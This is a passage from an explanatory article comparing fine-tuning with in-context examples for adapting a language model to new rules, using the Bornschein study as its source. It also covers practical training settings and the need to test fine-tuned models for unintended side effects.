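The additional examples barely improved prompts alone but greatly improved both kinds of fine-tuning. The combined method did best at every size.

It also beat fine-tuning alone on the step-following puzzle with reversed answers, which the model had struggled to learn from a prompt. With fewer than ten examples, fine-tuning alone scored higher than the methods that used examples in the prompt, but only because it was closer to guessing. The other methods solved the puzzle but gave the ordinary answer, which counted as wrong. A written instruction to give the opposite answer improved both kinds of fine-tuned model considerably.

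Fine-tuning may have raised the log-odds of the new rule before any examples were given, so the examples had to shift them less. This is only one possible explanation, because Bornschein and colleagues did not measure the starting log-odds and the effect of examples separately. Their fine-tuning was also supervised, and they did not test a default known to come from preference tuning.

The method is fairly practical. Most of the benefit of including examples in the training prompts came from the first one, and going beyond about five added little. Training a small set of added weights worked about as well as training the whole 9-billion-parameter model. The researchers chose training settings without a separate set of data by testing the model on each new example before adding it to the training data. This approach would suit a shop with only 150 past replies.

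Fine-tuning can also be unreliable. Even the best average above leaves 18% of answers wrong, though much of that reflects the difficulty of the tasks. Fine-tuning slightly worsened translation into English from two languages with little training data, and the persona experiments showed that narrow training can change a model's behaviour on unrelated questions. A fine-tuned model therefore needs the same final check as a prompt, plus tests on tasks the training wasn't meant to affect. When the developer replaces the underlying model, the shop owner has to repeat both the training and the tests.
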